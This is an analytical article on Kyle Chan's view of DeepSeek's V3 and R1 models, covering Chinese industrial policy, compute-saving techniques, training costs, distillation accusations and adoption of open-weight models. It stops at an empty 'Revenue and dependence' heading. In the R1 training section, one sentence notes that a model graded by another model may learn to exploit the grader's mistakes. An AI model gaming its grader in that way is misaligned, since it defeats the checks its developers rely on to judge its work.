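# Kyle Chan on DeepSeek and what it revealed about Chinese AI

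## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases and Kyle Chan's reading of them

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 as a side project, with funding from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he runs. It became known worldwide for two large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington who studies Chinese technology and industrial policy, has argued that the two models were a visible part of a much larger Chinese capability, in AI and well beyond it.

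### The models and the reaction to them

V3 is a general-purpose model of the kind that powers chatbots. R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The American company OpenAI had brought this approach to market a few months earlier with its model o1. According to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, R1 performed about as well as o1, and V3 about as well as OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that DeepSeek's own paper had R1 ahead of o1 on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Both DeepSeek models are open-weight (Chan usually says "open source"), meaning that anyone can download, run and adapt their trained parameters. They also use a mixture of experts, a design in which the model draws on only some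 of its parameters for each piece of text.

Markets reacted a week later. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, fell 18 percent and lost $589 billion in market value, according to Stanford FSI, before recovering about 9 percent the next day. Its share price had depended on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying more and more compute, the processing power needed for training models and for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). If a small Chinese company could match o1 cheaply, that expectation looked less safe. Rai and Purnell (2025) reported this doubt in *What is China's DeepSeek* on the day of the fall.

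In Washington, people worried about China. American companies were thought to have a comfortable lead in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and US export controls were meant to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Since 2023 those rules had barred even the H800, a chip Nvidia had made for Chinese buyers to comply with the 2022 rules. President Trump said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" (NTD, *The Man Behind the Chinese Hedge Fund That Spooked Silicon Valley*). On 8 April a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, which is published in full in *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025).

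### Chan's claim and when he made it

Before he turned to AI, Chan wrote a dissertation comparing how China and India build and run railways. He then found the Chinese state using many of the same tools and institutions to promote electric vehicles, batteries and solar power. He writes about this in a newsletter, High Capacity. In the first half of 2025 he was a postdoctoral researcher in sociology at Princeton and an adjunct researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. He later moved to Brookings, and in April 2026 he testified on AI competition before the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

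Chan's best-known remark about DeepSeek comes from a podcast interview with Grace Shao, AI Proem's *What the U.S. Misreads About China's Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*. He told Shao that DeepSeek had woken people up, but that to someone who followed several Chinese sectors it was "just the tip of the iceberg". The interview dates from the second half of 2025. In it, Chan places the DeepSeek moment "earlier in the year" and says he has just joined Brookings, while The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (2025) still placed him at Princeton on 1 June.

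Chan said that DeepSeek surprised people who followed Chinese AI closely, although the podcast's blurb says it did not surprise many China-watchers. They had expected such a prominent model to come from one of the big technology companies. But he thought it was "maybe not so surprising" that China could produce a model on a par, or nearly so, with the best American ones. He pointed to China's deep pool of engineers, its active developer community and the many papers by researchers from Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He also noted that Chinese firms had already caught up or pulled ahead in a long list of other industries, including batteries, robotics, shipbuilding and steel.

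The first half of this fits other accounts. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, wrote on 28 January that China's own AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024, though Shao remembers people in the industry talking about it some six months before R1. The second half is harder to check, since it is easy to call something "not so surprising" after it has happened.

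Chan said little about DeepSeek at the time. On 22 January 2025, two days after R1's release, he published an essay in High Capacity on China's industrial strengths. He didn't mention DeepSeek, but he remarked that a Chinese technology company without its own cutting-edge language model had become almost an oddity. For the following weeks, a partial index, Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*, lists only issues about foreign firms in China and Chinese factories abroad. His earliest known comments on DeepSeek are in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *February 6, 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025). He told the commission, which advises Congress, that V3 and R1 showed Chinese firms using "algorithmic innovations to squeeze more performance from limited compute resources", and that DeepSeek's advances were already improving the performance of AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese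 telecoms and electronics group. Both remarks were examples in a longer argument about how Chinese industrial policy adapts to setbacks, and in neither did he claim to have foreseen DeepSeek or something like it. The January essay makes his later account believable, but he did not forecast DeepSeek in it.

### Overlapping industries and the role of the state

In his essay of 22 January, *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*, Chan (2025) explains the idea behind the iceberg remark. He argues that China's strength lies less in any one industry than in having many related ones at once. He compares industrial policy to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece placed makes the remaining gaps easier to fill, and he names four ways industries help one another. A new industry finds nearby suppliers who can adapt parts to its needs. It also finds domestic buyers, whom the government can push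 to buy Chinese if they are reluctant. It can borrow know-how from existing industries, since a firm that makes inverters for solar plants has much of what it needs to make them for cars and trains. Finally, a component used in several industries reaches a larger scale and so a lower cost, as lithium batteries did through their use in phones, cars and grid storage.

His worked example is the electric car. Chinese battery makers such as CATL and BYD had learned to produce at volume for consumer electronics before they supplied carmakers. The phone industry contributed touchscreens and control systems, while the older car industry contributed brakes, seats and experience with factory robots. Cars and batteries then improved each other, which Chan calls "industrial coevolution". Firms also move between these industries. Xiaomi expanded from phones into cars, DJI from drones into lidar sensors,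 and Li Auto from cars into humanoid robots. Chan calls such companies Swiss Army knives.

In May 2025 Chan took the argument to a general audience in a New York Times essay headlined "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant." He told Shao that he wanted to correct the old picture of China as a maker of cheap household goods and to persuade American readers that a government can help private firms innovate. In conversation he was less sweeping than the headline. He said that trade barriers could check China's rise, and that if very broad AI did take off, America's huge investment in compute might give it the edge in the long run.

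The fullest account of the state's role is *Full Stack*, a RAND paper published on 26 June 2025 with Chan as lead author. Chan, Smith and colleagues describe policy that reaches every layer of the industry, from chips and computing centres to models and applications, and aims to make China the global leader in AI by 2030. In their reading, Chinese policymakers are trying to build a strong and resilient industry rather than win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some companies do pursue AGI, and the paper's key takeaways give DeepSeek as the example.

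Much of the support Chan describes is modest and local. City governments offer start-ups office space, introductions to customers and "compute vouchers", which subsidise access to public computing centres. He calls this support a tailwind and rejects the idea that officials dictate what companies do.

The commission that heard Chan in February reached a similar view of Chinese manufacturing that November. In its chapter *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), the commission describes an "industrial commons", a shared base of resources that Chinese firms can draw on, and says that advances in overlapping industries set off innovation in others. This gives Chan some support, but it isn't entirely independent, because he had described a "mutually reinforcing industrial base" to the commissioners.

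### How far DeepSeek can stand for China

DeepSeek is an awkward example of all this. In *DeepSeek*, an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, calls the company "very idiosyncratic" and advises people to pause before extrapolating from it. It was under no pressure to earn money. It had run its own data centre since about 2019, as quantitative funds tend to do, and so knew how to fit software closely to hardware. Liang had tried to raise venture capital and failed, because Chinese investors did not want to fund such an idealistic project. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, cited an essay by JS Tan, a doctoral student at MIT, which said that DeepSeek had no performance targets or rival internal teams, and in that respect looked more like the early OpenAI than like Tencent or Alibaba.

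Xu also objected more generally to treating DeepSeek as an example of industrial policy. A chipmaker such as China's SMIC is trying to catch up with others, so it can hire people who have done the work before, buy equipment and spend state subsidies on a known goal. At the frontier of AI, nobody knows how to make the next advance, and the labs are only months apart. If Xu is right, the success of industrial policy in high-speed trains is little evidence that the same methods will work for language models.

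The evidence on funding favours Xu. Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) describes quantitative funds as making up, more or less by accident, for venture capitalists' reluctance to back risky AI projects. High-Flyer was therefore not quite unique, but it was filling a gap in the Chinese system. A company with its own chips and data centre also had little need for compute vouchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that when Beijing drew up its early AI policy, its leaders were thinking of surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models.

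An article in Lawfare makes the opposing case, crediting DeepSeek's rise to the "vast political and financial ecosystem" that the government has built around AI and citing a Radio Free Asia investigation that ties the company to the Communist Party. Yet it also says that High-Flyer turned towards AI because of Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment, which is a form of state influence but hardly support.

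The economist Barry Naughton, who testified alongside Chan on 6 February, took a position between the two that seems closest to the facts. He attributed DeepSeek's success to an independent private firm with "commercial and individual motives", while crediting policy for educated people and a stable, supportive environment. He also observed that China does best in industries where entry is fairly easy and many firms compete, and worst where the state has to create the firm. When many firms compete, the winner may well be unusual, so DeepSeek's peculiarity does not show that its competitors are weak, though its success alone does not show how strong they are.

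Other Chinese laboratories had no affiliated hedge fund. In early 2025 Xu named several, including Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI, and said that they answered to investors or to internal profit goals. These companies did not fall well behind DeepSeek, which suggests that its unusual arrangements were not what made V3 and R1 possible. In his April 2026 evidence to the House committee, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan pointed to Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi and the work of another start-up, Z.ai, as well as to DeepSeek, though he put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. In July, he explained Moonshot's Kimi K3 to an American audience in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*.

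These laboratories are not independent tests, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and, as Chan notes, Z.ai adopted one of its designs for saving computation. They may also have drawn on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. It was referring largely to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Chan had told Congress in April that distillation was serious but did not fully explain what Chinese laboratories had achieved. Still, other Chinese laboratories were already building models before R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a technical overview from February 2025, discusses other Chinese models from the same few weeks and finds similar engineering in them.

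DeepSeek was the tip of an iceberg in the sense that other Chinese laboratories could also build models near the frontier. There is much less support for the larger claim that it was the tip of an industrial system running from batteries to ships. None of Chan's four mechanisms explains how electric cars led to R1, which came from a trading firm's money, skills and American chips. The links he describes mostly run from AI to cars, drones and robots, where Chinese manufacturing may well turn out to be an advantage.

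The state's role has also grown since. By 2026 government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, had disproportionate influence over what Chinese AI companies build, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. DeepSeek no longer relies only on its original backer either. The Information reported in June 2026 that it had closed a funding round of more than $7 billion. But by Xu's account DeepSeek had no investors to satisfy when it made V3 and R1, so its later finances are poor evidence of how it made them.

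## How Chinese labs get more from fewer chips

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 drew attention because they seemed to have needed so little compute to make. Chan attributes this to scarcity, an explanation he set out most fully in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (April 2026). US export controls keep the best AI chips out of China, and Chinese-made chips are weaker and harder to get. Chinese AI companies also have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese labs have therefore had to look for savings in the design of their models and the engineering around them. Chan said that American labs do this too, but that the work is much more central to research in China, "largely out of necessity".

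The argument is that scarcity made Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency, and that efficiency helps them keep up. Chan is fairly guarded about both claims. In *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary from early 2026, he called the Chinese approach only "partly" a matter of necessity and gave Beijing's policies as another cause. When he told Congress why Chinese laboratories are so close behind, he listed efficiency alongside chip smuggling, the use of computing centres abroad, and distillation.

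### How V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for each token (a word or part of a word). In this mixture-of-experts design, many layers consist of small networks called experts. The model scores how well each expert suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds the output of any shared experts, which process every token. The amount of calculation depends on the 37 billion active parameters, but the model can store what it has learned across all 671 billion.

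This works well only if the experts share the load evenly. When too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the other chips wait. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a gentler method, which adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the model decides where to send a token. After every training step, the system lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

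V3 also needs less memory to generate text. For each new token, a language model weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance, a process called attention. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far, and this store becomes very large over a long text. V3 instead stores one much shorter set of numbers per token, plus a small record of the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from these.

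DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so a single very large value can spoil the precision of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, added up the results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of a 16-bit version.

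DeepSeek's work on traffic between chips fits Chan's account best, because slow connections were the H800's main handicap. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips do both at once. They also sent each token to at most four machines and reserved 20 of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic.

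### Training R1 on answers a program can check

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it chose problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the model's code against tests. The model was also rewarded for formatting its answer correctly, but not for reasoning in a particular way. The first version, R1-Zero, saw no worked examples at this stage.

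In group relative policy optimization, the model writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0 (ignoring any reward for format). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method also saves some compute, because the standard alternative needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going.

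On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 in several further stages, using examples of readable reasoning and about 800,000 additional training samples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same test.

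The recipe saves human labour more than it saves compute. R1 does better by writing at length before it answers, which uses more compute per answer, and DeepSeek admits that R1 still reasons for too long on easy questions. The recipe also needs a reliable way to check answers. In creative writing, for example, another model has to grade them, and the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

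### Later methods

Most of the newer techniques that Chan names deal with long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), adds a small component that scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one token in sixty. The main mechanism's computation falls from the order of L² to L × k, where L is the length of the text and k is 2,048. The small component still processes every earlier token, but with far less computation for each. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with its previous model, and Z.ai adopted the design. Long texts remained a priority for DeepSeek in 2026. Its paper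 on V4, which *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) cites, has the subtitle "Towards highly efficient million-token context intelligence".

Moonshot instead combined ordinary attention with linear attention, for which the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. According to Chan, the result can handle up to a million tokens with far less compute and memory.

He also points to quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but it needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. Moonshot designed its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run in a 4-bit format, and Alibaba has pursued 4-bit versions of Qwen. In the Brookings commentary, Chan wrote that Alibaba's techniques could halve memory use without sacrificing performance. He was more careful before Congress, where he noted research showing that extremely low precision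 makes models worse.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The best-known figure about DeepSeek is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training. DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
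| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated plainly that the total leaves out its earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, hardware purchases and the training of R1.

These other costs are probably much larger. AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a much higher figure for hardware from SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 50,000 Nvidia chips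 of the H800's generation and 10,000 older ones.

That estimate is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources. Its count includes 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to keep quiet about them. A smaller count has firmer support. The Financial Times reported that by mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s, the best AI chips of the time, and had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, its $1.63 billion is the price of equipment that a hedge fund and an AI laboratory could use for years and for many purposes, not the cost of V3. The $5.576 million figure, similarly, does not measure what DeepSeek spent on research.

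CSIS defended DeepSeek against the charge of deception, though it wrongly stated that the $5.6 million excludes post-training. It quoted Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, who thought the final run was a poor guide to a model's true cost but a very useful measure of efficiency. Chan's argument is about efficiency, and DeepSeek does well on that measure. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a tenth of its figure for OpenAI's o1, although it calls the o1 figure speculative. American university researchers had also reproduced some of DeepSeek's results by the time CSIS published.

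### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

V3's traffic engineering is good evidence for Chan's argument. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections. A lab with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to develop these improvements. Liang also said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips. He added that money had never been a problem, which counts against the part of Chan's argument about capital, at least in DeepSeek's case.

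The other methods are less closely tied to the controls. DeepSeek's mixture of experts refines an older idea. Its technical report cites GShard, a Google design from 2021, as a traditional example, and the first American controls on AI chips came in October 2022. High-Flyer, as a trading firm, was obsessed with fast computing before then. CSIS adds that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, pursues efficiency and has a strong financial motive to do so. DeepSeek's gains fitted an existing trend of roughly threefold improvement each year from better algorithms and designs.

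CSIS was answering the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who had called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to export restrictions. Chan's claim is milder than Zhang's. He accepts that American labs do the same work and says only that Chinese labs depend on it more. This is plausible, since Epoch AI thinks a lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a failed gamble on a giant training run is very expensive. But it is hard to measure how much more Chinese labs depend on efficiency. They publish detailed reports, while American companies, as Chan observes, have pulled back from sharing their latest research, which makes American efforts to save compute less visible.

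Epoch AI objects that a more efficient method does not narrow the gap between Chinese and American laboratories if both can use it. Suppose that an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result makes these worth 200 and 20, so the gap is still tenfold. A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined.

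DeepSeek's openness strengthens the objection, because American companies can read its papers and apply the methods to far more chips. Chinese labs also copy. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the side with less compute enough to offset a tenfold difference. It also notes that large experiments need a lot of compute, and that some of the biggest advances, including reasoning models and the modern language model, came from OpenAI and Google.

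The savings still matter because they keep Chinese labs from falling further behind, and because a cheap model can win users without being the best. But DeepSeek does not treat efficiency as a substitute for compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists too little post-training compute as one reason open models lagged behind closed ones. DeepSeek spent more than 10 percent as much on post-training as on pre-training for V3.2, up from about 0.2 percent for V3.

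### Distillation as a rival explanation

Epoch AI's objection does not apply to distillation, because distillation helps the laboratory that is behind, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on material from R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, not far below R1's 79.8, although one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and a model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

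In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models. Early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT, and CSIS called the evidence "quite strong". That April, the House Select Committee on China judged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This could explain why a model would call itself ChatGPT without deliberate distillation, so that piece of evidence is weaker than CSIS supposed. But DeepSeek is outsiders' only source for this claim, and the claim covers only the base model, not the later stages of training, where distillation is most useful.

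In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic described distillation itself as common and legitimate, but objected that the companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions. By Anthropic's count, as given in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

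Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of similar length, they would total little more than 1 billion. On those figures, Claude's answers could have made a real difference to MiniMax and a much smaller one to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have chosen its questions well or also used other companies' models.

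The broadest accusation came on 20 November 2026, when the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. They traced much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models and found that American firms are helping to supply the training data, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The two chairmen wrote that federal investigations had caught major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers.

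Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and advisories from government agencies. They also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, but these companies use Chinese models and are unlikely to know much about how the developers trained them. The claim that harvesting took place on a large scale is credible, since OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. The word "much" is harder to justify, because it depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without the harvested answers.

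Chan made his case on distillation before the committees published, so it is not a reply to them. In April he told Congress that the campaigns were serious, but that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories had published genuine innovations which American researchers recognise. In July he argued that the narrow gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best American models made it much harder to credit distillation alone. The July argument is weaker, since very successful distillation might equally produce a narrow gap. His conclusion that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress is compatible with the committees' finding, because distillation could account for much of that progress and still leave a good deal unexplained.

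The published innovations are better evidence, but mainly about efficiency. A lab can't copy an attention mechanism by collecting Claude's answers, because the answers don't reveal how Claude computes them. V3's compressed memory and V3.2's sparse attention are therefore real engineering, and anyone with enough chips can download the models and measure the savings. But a lab can take knowledge and skill from another model's answers, and an efficient design is little evidence of where a model got them.

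R1-Zero comes closest to separating the effect of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning from that of OpenAI's answers. It gained more than 60 percentage points on AIME from rewards for correct answers, with no examples to imitate at that stage, so the reinforcement learning clearly works. But the base model's training data already included some of OpenAI's answers from the web, and DeepSeek says reinforcement learning picks out good solutions from those the base model can already produce. Measuring how much OpenAI's answers contributed would require training the same model twice, with and without them, and DeepSeek has little reason to publish that comparison because it has been accused of distillation.

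## Homegrown researchers and freely released models

Chan's main answer to those who credit Chinese progress to distillation is that Chinese laboratories employ a great many good researchers. In July 2026, he said there was "something real going on beneath the surface", referring to talent and resources. In April, he had testified to Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference.

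### Where the researchers trained and where they work

The figure comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They used samples of NeurIPS authors that the Paulson Institute collected in 2019 and 2022, and took the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, nearly half of the 2022 authors came from China, but only 28 percent of all the authors worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 42 percent at American ones.

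Sheehan and Zhuang have no 2022 figure for the share of Chinese-origin authors working in the United States, which was 56 percent in 2019. Even if everyone at a Chinese institution in 2022 came from China, they would make up only about three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors, so at least about two-fifths must have worked abroad. Most of those were probably in the United States, so Chan's "half" includes many people who were doing research there.

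The workplace figures are better evidence for his claim. Chinese institutions raised their share from 11 to 28 percent in three years, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Returning emigrants probably explain little of this. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Only ten had moved to Chinese institutions, though one was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. It seems more likely that a growing number of good graduates never left China.

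DeepSeek's own staff fit that pattern. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of everyone credited on the company's five main papers, using the institutions listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

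| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with US affiliations had spent just one year there. But experience abroad was more common among the company's core researchers. Of the 31 people credited on all seven papers, only ten had recorded careers entirely in China. The authors with American experience were also the most cited.

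These records have serious gaps. OpenAlex lists where people were when they published, so it misses a master's degree abroad that produced no papers. It is also hard to tell from authorship alone what someone did. The V3 paper credits 197 people, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

The catalogue may also mix up people who share a name. The American institutions in the first study include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and the drug maker Pfizer, where few people would be expected to build language models. Zegart and Johnston describe Liang himself as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but the Chinese journalist who interviewed him in 2024 described an entirely local background. Such mistakes would overstate DeepSeek's American ties, although unrecorded study abroad would understate them. The finding that about half the staff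 never left China is therefore approximate, but most of them probably did build their careers there. Authorship records can't show how much of V3 or R1 came from the researchers' skill and how much from chips or other companies' models.

### How DeepSeek hires, and why Liang gave its work away

Liang gave the interview in July 2024 to Waves, part of the Chinese media group 36Kr, and ChinaTalk translated it. He said that DeepSeek's people were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies and others a few years out of university. Nobody on the team behind V2, the model before V3, had come back from overseas. The staff appear somewhat more experienced and better travelled in the Hoover figures, but those cover more people and include even brief visits abroad.

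Liang looked for passion and curiosity when hiring, and said that many of his staff wanted to do research more than to make money. They had no fixed roles, and anyone could use the company's chips without asking permission. The compressed memory that V3 inherited from V2 began this way. While studying how attention methods had changed, a young researcher thought of an alternative, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang believed that China's best people were underrated because so few Chinese companies gave them hard problems.

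Openness was part of what DeepSeek offered researchers. Liang said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, and that researchers get a great sense of accomplishment from seeing others follow their work. He saw open source as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Asked what would stop competitors from copying DeepSeek, he said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that the company's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He also promised that DeepSeek would stay open source.

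Liang said this six months before R1 made the company famous, so he was not explaining a success after the fact, though a founder who is trying to recruit has reason to talk this way. There is some evidence that the reward he described is real. The median number of citations for a DeepSeek author rose from 249 to 681 between the two Hoover studies, and Johnston and Zegart attribute this partly to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 work. However, those citations come from published papers, and a company can publish its methods without releasing a model's weights.

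### Winning users without the best model

Chan argues that releasing the weights as well benefits users. Developers can fit an open-weight Chinese model to their own data and machines, or pay a cloud company a low price to run it for them. Closed American models are usually more capable, but they cost more, and the user's data goes to the company that runs them. Chan told Congress that free downloads had made Chinese models popular with developers who want strong performance but have to watch their costs.

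In July 2026 Chan described the trade-off as "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the price. He named no test, so the figure is best read as an impression. The missing capabilities may hardly matter to a company that wants to summarise customer complaints, but may be essential to one that wants to find an obscure flaw in a large program. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier.

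Airbnb is the sort of customer Chan has in mind. The two House committees that reported on Chinese models in November 2026 found that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), these include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

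Downloads are the most quoted measure of adoption. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. The House committees put the Chinese share at 41 percent for the year before their report. The two counts may use different methods, but the rise is so large that this probably does not explain all of it. A download shows only that someone fetched a copy. Automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, and a company can serve millions of customers from one copy.

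Derivative models, the adapted versions that developers publish, are better evidence that people are building something. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. That count includes many hobbyist experiments and leaves out private versions like Airbnb's.

Actual usage would be the best measure, but nobody can see all of it. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, publishes statistics on its own traffic, but these exclude models that companies run themselves, so the committees had to ask companies what they used. DoorDash told them it had put 25 families of Chinese models to real use, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and the public found out only when an independent developer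 recognised the Moonshot model.

Chinese models are clearly ahead among open models, but the download and derivative figures leave out closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, because nobody can download them. A 41 percent share of downloads is therefore very different from a 41 percent share of the world's AI use.

### Revenue and dependence

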